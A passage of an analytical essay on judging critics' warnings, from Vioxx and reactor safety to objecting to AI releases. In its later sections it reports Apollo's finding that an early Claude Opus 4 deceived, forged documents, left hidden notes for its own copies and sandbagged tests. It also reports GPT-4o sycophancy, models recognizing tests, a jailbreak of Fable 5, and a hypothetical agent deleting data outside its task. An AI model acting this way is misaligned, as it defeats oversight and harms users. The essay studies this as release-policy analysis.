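His study was less conclusive than the story suggests. Graham and his colleagues published it in *The Lancet* as *Risk of acute myocardial infarction and sudden cardiac death* (2005), after correcting which patients qualified. In the corrected results, the high-dose risk was 3.58 times that of Celebrex, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.27 to 10.11. The interval was wide because only ten of the 8,143 patients with serious heart disease had been taking the high dose. The low-dose risk was 1.47 times that of Celebrex, with an interval from 0.99 to 2.17, so it narrowly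 missed the standard of proof that Graham had attacked.

### How many heart attacks?

Graham first estimated from the Kaiser results that Vioxx had caused nearly 28,000 extra heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the United States. He told the Senate that this was extremely conservative and gave a range of 88,000 to 139,000 cases, 30 to 40 percent of them probably fatal. Steven Galson, who ran the FDA's drug center, called the estimates "irresponsible" and "junk science," according to KFF Health News' *FDA Allows Research on Painkiller Vioxx by Graham To Be Published*. CBS News' *Insider* misreported the first figure as 27,785 deaths, though it included people who had survived.

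The larger estimate multiplied the years Americans had spent on the drug by the normal heart attack rate and by the extra risk in Merck's two trials, which was fivefold at high doses and double at standard ones. Using the published Kaiser risks instead gives an estimate of roughly 48,000 to 77,000. That may be too low, because the Kaiser study compared Vioxx with Celebrex, which may carry its own heart risk.

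Later research supports Graham on the danger but doesn't settle the total. In *Analysis and recommendations for Agency action regarding non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs*, an internal FDA review from April 2005, Jenkins and Seligman concluded that Vioxx, Celebrex and Bextra, a third drug of the same type, all raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes, and that nobody could yet rank them by risk. They found that studies of patient records were mostly too inconsistent to detect a modest increase in risk, except possibly for high-dose Vioxx.

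*The Tell-Tale Heart* (Brownstein, Sordo and colleagues, 2007) found that heart attack admissions at two Boston hospitals were 18.5 percent higher while Vioxx was on sale, and that the excess disappeared within a month of the drug's withdrawal. But nearly a million Americans a year were hospitalized for heart attacks, so a rise that large across the country would have meant some 800,000 extra cases in five years, about six times Graham's highest figure. Vioxx can hardly have caused the whole increase in Boston.

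Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026) used British records for the latest check, *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*. They found that current users had an 18 percent higher risk of heart attack, stroke or heart failure than past users. When they compared patients with themselves at earlier times, the increase was 83 percent. Higher doses looked no worse than lower ones, but their higher-dose group started at 25 milligrams a day, which Graham had counted as a standard dose. They concluded that such records could have revealed the problem within two years of the drug's launch, which supports Graham's complaint that the FDA was slow.

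### Ten drugs out of twelve

Graham told the senators that he had recommended withdrawing 12 drugs in his career and that only two, Accutane and the arthritis drug Arava, were still on sale. Because he gave the total, his record is more informative than Wolfe's count of 28 withdrawn drugs. But he also said that his research had led to several of the withdrawals, so his record partly measures his influence rather than his accuracy. If the FDA had trusted him too readily, some harmless drugs would have come off the market too, and his record would have looked just as good.

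Independent evidence is a better test of a warning. Britain withdrew the diabetes drug Rezulin in December 1997, more than two years before the United States did. The reporter David Willman linked Lotronex, a drug for irritable bowel syndrome, to five deaths. Graham counted Lotronex among the withdrawals he had contributed to, but the FDA had let it back on the market by the time he testified. His ten withdrawn drugs also include Trovan, an antibiotic withdrawn only from outpatient use. Without those two, eight of the 12 had been fully withdrawn.

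At the same hearing he named five more drugs that worried him. A Public Citizen analyst who was there told HealthDay that there was an audible gasp (*How Safe Are the 5 Drugs?*, 2004).

| Drug | What Graham said in 2004 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Bextra (pain) | It had the same heart risks as Vioxx and needed more study | Pfizer stopped selling it in April 2005 when the FDA asked it to, over heart risks and severe skin reactions |
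| Meridia (weight loss) | He doubted that the benefits outweighed the risks of high blood pressure and stroke | Abbott withdrew it in October 2010. The FDA (2010) cited a trial with 16 percent more heart attacks, strokes and similar events than on a placebo, though no more deaths |
| Accutane (acne) | The FDA should restrict sales at once because the drug causes birth defects | A compulsory registry for patients began in 2006. Generic versions are still on sale |
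| Serevent (asthma) | A trial had shown with 90 percent certainty that it caused asthma deaths | It stayed on sale. In 2017 the FDA kept its strongest warning for use without an inhaled steroid and dropped it for inhalers that combine the two |
| Crestor (cholesterol) | The FDA should examine reports of kidney failure | It stayed on sale, and a large trial in 2008 found that it prevented heart attacks and strokes |

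Graham had not asked for all five drugs to be withdrawn, so counting the two that left the market is a poor way to score his list. It is fairer to say that he was right about Meridia, largely right about Bextra, and right about Serevent when patients take it alone. His warning about Crestor came closest to being wrong, although a 2022 study of health records found slightly more kidney failure among Crestor users than among users of a similar drug.

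All five problems were already known. Fox News reported at the time that Serevent had carried the FDA's strongest warning since 2003, that Public Citizen had petitioned against Meridia in 2002, and that FDA advisers had already asked for tighter controls on Accutane. The list shows good judgment, which is useful in a regulator but less impressive than foresight.

### The reactor forecasts

The Union of Concerned Scientists made numerical predictions about reactors, which people can now compare with what happened. In August 1974 the AEC published a draft study in which a team led by the MIT engineer Norman Rasmussen judged the risk to the public from reactor accidents to be negligible. The team put the chance of a meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year.

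That autumn Henry Kendall and Sidney Moglewer, an aerospace analyst, responded on behalf of UCS and the Sierra Club. According to Gruss's *Union of Concerned Scientists Criticizes AEC Safety Report*, they estimated the risk of a reactor accident in the early 1980s at over 400 times the study's figure. They also complained that in the AEC's public summaries, the "restrictions, limitations and uncertainties have all dwindled and vanished."

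An independent American Physical Society panel took a position between the two in April 1975. According to FAS Public Interest Report's *American Physical Society Reports on Light-Water Reactor Safety* (1975), the panel had no confidence in the study's absolute probabilities but found no reason for substantial short-range concern about accidents.

A 1977 UCS report forecast that the country could expect over 14,000 deaths from nuclear accidents before 2000 if it went ahead with a large nuclear program, according to Brown, in *Cambridge-Based Scientists Predict Nuclear Related Deaths*. According to the report, as many as 1,000 plants might be running by then. Kendall expected "one or two or three major nuclear accidents." Douglas Cooper, a Harvard physicist who had advised the NRC, replied that the Rasmussen study overstated the effects of an accident, if anything, partly because it had assumed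 unusually bad weather.

The NRC then commissioned a review under the physicist Harold Lewis, who had also led the Physical Society's panel. In September 1978 his group praised the study's methods but concluded that it had greatly understated the uncertainty of its estimates. The group could not say whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, and it found that the summary described the report poorly. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer considered the overall risk estimate reliable. About ten weeks later a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down.

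The complaint about the summaries therefore held up very well, but the multiple of 400 did not, at least if it referred to meltdowns. It would imply one meltdown for every 50 years that a reactor runs, or about eight in the United States between 1980 and 1984, and there were none. The newspaper account doesn't make clear whether Kendall and Moglewer meant the probability of an accident or the number of deaths to expect, so they might have had a defense. The official figure, a 1 in 20,000 chance of a meltdown for each year a reactor runs, did badly too. American reactors had run for only about 500 years in total when the Three Mile Island accident happened, which would put the chance of a meltdown by then at 2 or 3 percent.

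The 14,000 deaths in the forecast did not occur. Three Mile Island released little radioactivity, and researchers have found no clear effect on the health of people nearby. But the forecast assumed a much larger nuclear program than the one that was built. Steady growth to 1,000 plants would have meant about 12,000 reactor-years of operation between 1977 and 2000, while American plants accumulated about 2,200. If Kendall was right to expect around two major accidents in the larger program, the smaller one had about a 70 percent chance of having none. The outcome therefore neither refutes nor confirms UCS's forecast.

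UCS also made a clearer mistake in its first report, in 1971, which said that emergency cooling was likely to fail. When the AEC's successors ran the long-delayed test on a small reactor in Idaho in December 1978, the emergency water cooled the core, and the cladding stayed cooler than the computer programs had predicted. A test on a small reactor cannot show for certain what a large one would do, but the critics had asked for this test.

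### "Crying wolf" about AI

Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, has said that people are discounting warnings about AI because "systems keep being released and keep not ending the world." Whether they are right to do so depends on what the critics predicted. If a critic had put the risk of catastrophe at 1 percent for each of twenty releases, the chance of all twenty being harmless would be 82 percent. If the critic had said 50 percent each time, people would be right to stop trusting their warnings.

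One famous example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. The company released only a small version because it feared that people would use the full one to write misleading news, impersonate others and automate spam. Its announcement called the decision an experiment and said the company wasn't sure it was right, though in the popular version of the story OpenAI declared the model "too dangerous to release" and was laughed at. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far.

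The warning was a false alarm about GPT-2 itself, though a modest one that OpenAI checked and reported within nine months. It was still reasonable as a warning about where the technology was heading. By 2024 NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites, had counted more than a thousand sites that published mostly machine-written articles. Nobody can tell whether the 2019 delay did any good.

Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Elon Musk and thousands of others signed the Future of Life Institute's pause letter of March 2023, which called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The signatories asked whether society should risk losing control of its civilization, but they gave no date or probability. They argued that developers should build powerful systems only once they were confident that the risks were manageable.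 Detractors nonetheless remember the letter as a prediction that the next model would end civilization.

No laboratory took the six-month pause the 2023 letter asked for, and companies trained many stronger models without a catastrophe. This doesn't refute the letter, which hadn't predicted one, but it does weaken the case that the pause was urgent, and the signers had left themselves no result to cite in reply. The letter's complaint about a race that nobody could control has held up better. By the autumn of 2026, after three more years of racing, the heads of the largest laboratories were themselves calling for a slower pace.

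Some advocates made a related mistake by proposing strict rules for models that turned out to be ordinary. In 2023 The Future Society, a research group, proposed strict requirements for models trained with as few as 10²³ calculations, a level that Meta's freely available Llama 2 had already passed. Listeners will reasonably take a proposed threshold as a sign of where the proposer thinks danger begins, even though it is not a forecast of disaster. If models keep passing such thresholds without incident, listeners should trust the next one less.

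After OpenAI released GPT-5 to a lukewarm reception in August 2025, David Sacks of the White House said that "the Doomer narratives were wrong." His colleague Sriram Krishnan said that the notion of imminent artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly everything, had been "effectively proven wrong."

Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* describes interviews with 20 people who study or advocate AI safety. Most said they expected dangerous systems to arrive slightly later than they had thought a year earlier. Russell said the case for concern "isn't about imminence." That is true of his own argument, but less true of a movement whose best-known forecast was called *AI 2027*. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led that forecast, called the two officials' posts "deranged and/or dishonest."

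Kokotajlo could have made the simpler point that a forecast about 2027 can't fail in 2025. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2023 that AI smarter than people would arrive in 5 to 20 years, and nobody can call that wrong before 2043. One disappointing product was weak evidence about either forecast. Within a year, more than a thousand employees of the leading AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which warned that AI might soon automate AI research, so Krishnan's announcement now looks like the more premature claim.

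Critics can also avoid failed forecasts by not making any. Eliezer Yudkowsky has repeatedly declined to say when he expects dangerous AI to arrive. He may be right that nobody can know, and a disaster that comes without earlier signs would leave no chance to learn from false alarms. But without forecasts of timing to check, listeners have to judge his warning on the argument alone.

Opponents sometimes cite other people's records instead of the critic's own. The investor Sarah Guo has said that everything from trains to electricity was once considered the end of the world. Some Victorian doctors did think railway travel drove passengers mad, and Thomas Edison campaigned against his rival's alternating current, but neither was a serious prediction of human extinction. Past technology scares are still a fair reason to start out skeptical, though once a critic has a record, it is better evidence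 than other people's.

### What to write down

A useful entry records the date, the product, the harm, its probability, the deadline, and the evidence that would settle the question. When Graham testified against Meridia in 2004, the trial that later led to its withdrawal had been running for almost two years. He could have predicted, with say a 70 percent chance, that the trial would find more heart attacks and strokes among patients taking Meridia than among those taking a placebo. Six years later, anyone could have scored that prediction without asking whether he had influenced the FDA.

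The entry should also include the warning's conditions, because people soon forget them. UCS's estimate of 14,000 deaths depended heavily on how many plants the country built. The group could have given a rate per reactor-year, which would have stayed meaningful whatever that number was.

Once the record has enough entries, the critic can score it. The usual method is one the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. For each entry, the critic squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the harm happened, 0 if it did not), then averages the results. Lower scores are better. If one of ten products proves harmful, a critic who gave each a 10 percent chance of harm scores 0.09, and one who gave each a 90 percent chance scores 0.73. Someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25.

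Critics who warn of rare disasters also need to predict smaller events. Kendall could have given odds on the Idaho cooling test. A researcher who expects people to lose control of AI can say which behaviors should appear in laboratory tests beforehand, and by when. If those behaviors don't appear by then, the researcher should lower their estimate of the risk, though the danger may still be real.

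Revisions should include the old figure, the new figure and the reason for the change. The *Lancet* paper says it revised the earlier version to correctly apply its rules for including patients, and readers can see that the main result moved only from 3.7 to 3.58. AI forecasters who move their dates should do the same, because an unexplained change looks like an attempt to escape a failed prediction.

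Recording the other side's predictions also helps. Merck's claim that a protective effect of naproxen explained its trial result was a prediction that later studies could test, and the Kaiser study found no such effect.

Opponents will quote the warnings that turned out to be wrong. They would probably have found most of these even without the record, and probably would not have mentioned the total number of warnings.

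## Opposing the release of an AI model

A critic with a good record still has to reach someone who can act on the warning. For an AI model, that person almost always works for the company that built it.

### Who can stop a release

As of December 2026, neither the United States nor the European Union makes developers obtain a license before releasing a model. The developer decides, usually under its own safety framework, a published set of rules on which test results require safeguards or stop a release. At Anthropic, staff experts report their findings, colleagues comment, and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final judgment on the risk, according to Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview. (A system card is the long report on testing that a company publishes with a model.)

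A company's own framework can delay a release. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, OpenAI said it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in its unreleased model Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow its work on Astra until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the "critical" rating on September 1. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released Astra two days later. Its *Safety overview* (2026) describes the added protections and concedes that Astra is harder to monitor.

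A critic who called Astra dangerous in August would have been agreeing with OpenAI, which had rated the model "Critical." That rating only meant that the model needed stronger safeguards, and within four weeks the company judged that it had them. In April, Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* had complained of "a private company grading its own homework" in the case of an earlier model.

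Outside testers can advise the developer but have no formal veto over a release. Some are private groups, such as Apollo Research, which looks for deception in models, and others are government bodies, such as Britain's AI Security Institute. They get early access because the developer agrees to it.

### Two interventions from Washington

President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, asks developers to let the government examine their most powerful models for up to 30 days before release, according to Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models*. Participation is voluntary, unlike the FDA review that thalidomide's maker had to go through.

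The government soon went beyond the order. On June 9 Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and blocked risky requests, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a few trusted partners. Officials had tried and failed to stop the launch, according to the Miami Herald, citing Axios. AI experts at Amazon then found a jailbreak that got past Fable 5's safeguards, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get approval before any foreign national used either form, and the company suspended access to both. Fortune (2026) reported on July 1 that Anthropic had its models back and had promised to let federal authorities test future models before release.

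Two weeks after the administration intervened with Anthropic, the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners, the first such request before a launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI complied but said this was not how it preferred to release models. The administration lifted the limits on about July 8, after the Commerce Department's testers had examined the model, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and DW reported the general launch that week.

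The officials who objected to Fable 5 failed to persuade, but within three days of its launch they had a demonstrated fault and a legal order. Their legal ground was shaky. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export-control law unprecedented. Anthropic asked for a statutory process and said that such action, applied broadly, could "essentially halt" new frontier models. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* (2026) finds it hard to see a coherent strategy in the administration's moves.

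The Amazon experts come closest to technical critics in this case, and they had a working jailbreak, which is hard to dispute. But Amazon both invests in Anthropic and sells rival models, so people outside the government had good reason to want to see the evidence.

### What the laws let an outsider do

Four sets of rules now apply, or soon will, to the largest developers.

| Law | What large developers must do | What an outsider can do before a release |
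|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days | Nothing formal. Members of the public can report an incident once it has happened |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation | Nothing formal |
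| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 | Nothing formal |
| The European Union's AI Act, whose rules for the most powerful models regulators could enforce from August 2026 | Test models, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents | A panel of independent scientists can alert the European Commission to a dangerous model. The Commission can restrict or withdraw it |

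No law in the table gives an outsider the standing that the reactor intervenors had. The European panel comes closest, but the Commission picks its members. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have barred some releases outright, and so would the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed.

These laws still help critics who can show that a company broke its own published framework or made a false statement about catastrophic risk, because California's attorney general can sue over either. They don't help critics who think the framework is too weak, so it makes sense to state an objection in the framework's own terms wherever the evidence allows.

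### Apollo Research and Claude Opus 4

In 2025 Anthropic hired Apollo to test an early version of Claude Opus 4 for sabotage and deception. Apollo reported that the model deceived strategically more than any other frontier model it had studied. In some tests the model tried to write self-spreading programs, forged legal documents and left hidden notes for later copies of itself. Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice, and that the model could not yet cause a catastrophe this way. But it found the rate of deception so high that it wrote, "we advise against deploying this model either internally or externally."

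Anthropic wrote in the model's system card that the results largely matched what its own staff had seen. It attributed most of the problem to the early version's readiness to obey harmful instructions from whoever had set it up. The company found that it had mistakenly left out the only training data covering such instructions, though it did not think this was the sole cause.

The system card also criticizes the tests. Most told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost," none used an ordinary prompt, and the scenarios had toy company names such as "SocialMedia Co." These complaints were fair, like the AEC's reply that its 9-inch core did not resemble a power reactor. Anthropic still called the rise in deception since its previous model highly concerning.

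The company retrained the model and released it in May 2025 without repeating Apollo's tests on the final version. It said it had no Apollo results for that version, but that its own tests of similar scenarios suggested the model now behaved roughly like others on the market. A commenter on *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, thought it strange to hire Apollo, receive that advice and not hire it again for the final tests. The commenter also thought companies that neither admit nor address such risks were far worse.

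Apollo's objection had a clear finding and remedy, and in a narrow sense it succeeded, since Anthropic never sold the version Apollo had tested. It is hard to give Apollo much credit, because Anthropic says it already knew about the problem. Apollo also didn't publish what would lead it to withdraw its advice. If Apollo had asked Anthropic to repeat the same tests and keep the rate of deception to the previous model's level, Anthropic would have had to produce a number or explain why it had none.

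Anthropic deserves credit for publishing advice against its own product, whereas the AEC released its experts' doubts only under threat of a lawsuit. But Anthropic published the advice when it released the model, so outsiders could not consider it beforehand.

### The GPT-4o update

The objection to OpenAI's GPT-4o update was much vaguer, and the company overruled it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version of ChatGPT's model did well on automated tests in April 2025, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. But some of the company's expert testers, who talk to each model at length before launch, said its behavior "felt" slightly off.

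OpenAI released the update on April 24 and 25. By Sunday, April 27, managers could see that it was flattering users, feeding their anger and urging them to make impulsive decisions. They began restoring the old version the next day and finished about 24 hours later. OpenAI wrote that launching it had been "the wrong call."

Even weak evidence can justify a short delay when users lose little by waiting. OpenAI's testers had offered no number, mechanism or remedy, and several were more worried about the model's tone than about flattery. Managers who prefer measurements to a vague unease will usually be right, and OpenAI has not published how often its testers feel uneasy about models that turn out fine. But the old version was working well, so waiting another week would have done users very little harm.

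The week would have been long enough to test that feeling. A tester could have asked both versions a few hundred leading questions and compared the answers. The company already had researchers working on related problems, but the tests a model had to pass before launch did not include one for sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user).

OpenAI changed its procedures more after the rollback than Anthropic, by its own account, did in response to Apollo's advice. OpenAI added tests for sycophancy and promised to treat issues such as deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was testers' judgment. The testers had been right, but OpenAI made this promise only after a public failure.

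### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general sale after tests showed that it could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. The company gave the model to a small number of partners, who would use it to find and repair weaknesses in software.

According to a footnote in the system card, Anthropic's safety framework did not require the restriction. The company had concluded that catastrophic risks remained low, partly because the framework covers only catastrophes, not a wave of ordinary break-ins. Anthropic restricted the model on its own judgment, so a critic who wanted the same treatment for another company's model could not have cited a rule.

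Skeptics suspected hype, because a company that warns its product is powerful is also advertising it. They pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about as well on several hacking tests and that nothing terrible had followed its release. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence two months later and distinguished between two skills.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks to measure how well models exploit known flaws. It found Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the trend, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. Some skeptics had compared GPT-5.5 with an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview, or used tests on which both models scored near the maximum.

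The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Serious vulnerabilities reported by 21 organizations were 142 percent above their 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May, but the partners also had up to $100 million in credits to spend on the search. In curl, a heavily audited piece of software, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer said he saw no evidence that it was better than earlier tools.

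The British government's testers had reached a similarly mixed view. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model was the first to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Because the network had no active defenders, the testers could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

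Anthropic's warning held up fairly well under this scrutiny, with half of it confirmed and half in doubt. Outsiders could check the warning because the company had made two specific claims and let other people test the model. The company's remedy was also temporary, as Fable 5 went on general release in June with safeguards that Anthropic says block high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity.

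### Advisers and employees in 2026

In January 2026 OpenAI briefed its advisory board on well-being about a planned "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT write erotica. The board unanimously opposed it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*. Members argued that it could foster unhealthy dependence and that minors would get around the age check. One said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach."

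The board could only advise, but in March the company put the feature on hold indefinitely. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reports that staff and investors had also objected, and that the age check had classified about 12 percent of minors as adults. With 100 million underage users a week, that would be about 12 million children. The error rate probably mattered more than the memorable phrase, because it replaced a prediction that minors would get in with a measurement of how many.

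Employees who oppose a release rarely do so in public, so outsiders seldom learn about the objections a company overruled. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, made a broader complaint when he quit. In an October essay in *The Atlantic*, he wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that the rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices.

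Robinson probably knew better than almost anyone how hurried the launches were. But outsiders can't check an objection to a company's culture the way they can check a test result, and OpenAI could answer it with a general assurance. One example, such as a test cut short before a launch, might have strengthened his case, if he was free to describe one. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Robinson wants AI companies to run like nuclear plants. Federal inspectors, hostile intervenors and the accident at Three Mile Island pushed American reactor operators to become that careful.

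### What reactor critics had and AI critics lack

Kendall and Ford had a hearing with a public record and could question the AEC's experts under oath. No AI critic has had such a hearing. The closest thing to a shared record is the material behind some company reports. Anthropic removed parts of its risk report on Mythos Preview before publication, but says it gives the full text to its technical staff and an internal team of skeptics, and will give it to some outside reviewers, who can comment on whether the cuts were appropriate. Those reviewers will see more than the public did at the AEC, but Anthropic chooses them, and they can't compel engineers to answer questions.

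AI companies also move much faster. The hearing on reactor cooling took nearly two years to produce a rule, and thalidomide was under review for about 18 months. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after first warning about it. By the time a critic has tested one version, the company may be selling the next, as happened to Apollo. An objection stays relevant longer if it comes with a test that anyone can rerun on later versions.

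AI critics have two advantages. Anyone with an account can test a released model hundreds of times in an afternoon, whereas nobody could test a power reactor by breaking its main pipe. A company that runs a model on its own computers can also withdraw it within a day, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, much faster than a manufacturer can recall a drug.

That second advantage disappears if the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. People can then copy the model and run it themselves, and no order can retrieve the copies. A critic can reasonably ask for more evidence before such a release than before one the company could reverse. The harm from delay also deserves more careful thought, because open models let researchers and small companies work without the developer's permission.

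An AI model may notice that it is being tested, a problem that older industries rarely faced with their products. Apollo found that the early version of Opus 4 could deliberately underperform when it learned that a high score would lead its developers to withdraw it. In 414 simulated conversations with the final version, Anthropic found only 5 in which the model seemed to remark that the situation was artificial, compared with 18 for Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model from the same release. Newer models make such remarks far more often, and a model may notice a test without saying so. In early 2026, Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the model kept remarking that it was being tested.

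If a model recognizes a share *s* of its tests and always behaves well in those, only *n*(1 − *s*) of *n* clean runs provide evidence about its failure rate. The rule of three's upper bound on that rate then rises from 3/*n* to 3/(*n*(1 − *s*)). For 3,000 clean runs, the bound is 0.1 percent if the model recognizes none of the tests, 0.2 percent if it recognizes half, and 1 percent if it recognizes nine in ten. A critic who relies on a clean result, or a developer who offers one, should estimate *s* first.

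### An objection written out

Suppose a testing company has early access to an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself. The testers run it 400 times on ordinary office work, and in 2 runs it deletes data unrelated to the task. The developer expects customers to run it a million times a month. All the figures in this example are invented.

A written objection could say:

- Finding: The agent deleted data outside its task in 2 of 400 runs, or 0.5 percent. The 95 percent interval runs from about 0.06 to 1.8 percent. At a million runs a month, that means between 600 and 18,000 such deletions, with 5,000 as the best single estimate.
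- Remedy: The developer can release the agent on schedule, but the agent should ask the user before deleting anything outside the folder it is working in.
- Cost of delay: The testers considered asking for a two-week delay and rejected it, because users would lose about 250,000 hours of saved work. The confirmation step would take up about 420 hours of users' time over the same two weeks.
- Interests: The developer is paying for these tests, and the testers would like to do more of them. They also work for one of its competitors. One of them signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI training.
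- What would end the objection: No such deletions in 3,000 fresh runs, with the confirmation step switched off.

The delay figure assumes that each run saves the user half an hour and that two weeks would bring half a million runs, for a total of 250,000 hours saved. If repairing a stray deletion takes four hours on average, repairs over those two weeks would take 10,000 hours at the estimated rate and 36,000 at the top of the interval. Both are far below 250,000, so a delay would be justified only if the average deletion did much more harm, equivalent to around 100 hours of work at the estimated rate.

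The confirmation step is easy to defend. If the agent has to ask in 1 run out of 20 and the user needs a minute to answer, the questions take about 420 hours over 500,000 runs. Even at the low end of the interval for the failure rate, users would lose 1,200 hours to deletions. The testers have seen only two failures, but they can justify the request without knowing the true rate.

If the agent completes 3,000 runs without a failure, the rule of three puts its failure rate below 0.1 percent, or about 1,000 deletions a month. An agent that still deleted stray data in 0.5 percent of runs would have less than a one in a million chance of passing. The runs have to use new tasks, because the developer could train the agent to handle the two it failed. If each run takes 20 minutes and the developer does a hundred at a time, the test takes 10 hours, so the developer can hardly argue that it amounts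 to a ban.

### The developer's best reply

A developer can question the testers' 400 tasks, as Anthropic questioned Apollo's scenarios. If many of them involved full disks or vague instructions to tidy up, the failure rate in ordinary use is probably lower. If both failures came from the same kind of task, the testers have found one fault, and the interval is too narrow because it treats every run as independent. The testers can answer both points by publishing the tasks.

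The comparison with the current product is harder to answer. According to *Overview*, an online summary of the Mythos Preview system card, the rate of destructive actions in Anthropic's tests fell from 25 percent to 0.8 percent over two generations. If the agent people already use deletes stray data in 2 percent of runs, keeping them on it for two more weeks would cause 7,500 more deletions than moving them to the new one. That would defeat a request for delay, but not a request for the confirmation step, which the developer could add to both agents. The testers should still have run the older agent on the same 400 tasks before writing anything.

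Confirmation steps also work less well than the testers assume, because people who see the same question every day stop reading it. If users approve nine requests in ten without looking, the step prevents only about 1,000 hours of damage at the estimated rate, and only 120 at the bottom of the interval, which is less time than the questions take. The developer could suggest automatic backups, which don't depend on users' attention.

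Requiring zero failures in 3,000 runs is also too strict. An agent that failed in 0.02 percent of runs, a 25-fold improvement, would have a 45 percent chance of failing at least once. The developer could propose 10,000 runs with up to 4 failures allowed. An agent with a 0.1 percent failure rate would pass that test 3 percent of the time, and the improved agent would pass about 95 percent of the time. The testers lose nothing by accepting, as long as both sides agree on the new rule before the runs begin.

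The developer could instead skip the laboratory and release the agent to 1 percent of users. That would produce 10,000 real runs in a month and, at the estimated rate, about 50 stray deletions, which the developer would log and try to repair. Work for real customers would give the agent fewer signs that it was being tested, and the developer could withdraw it within a day. This is probably the better experiment, and the testers should say so, provided the developer lets them count the deletions in the logs.
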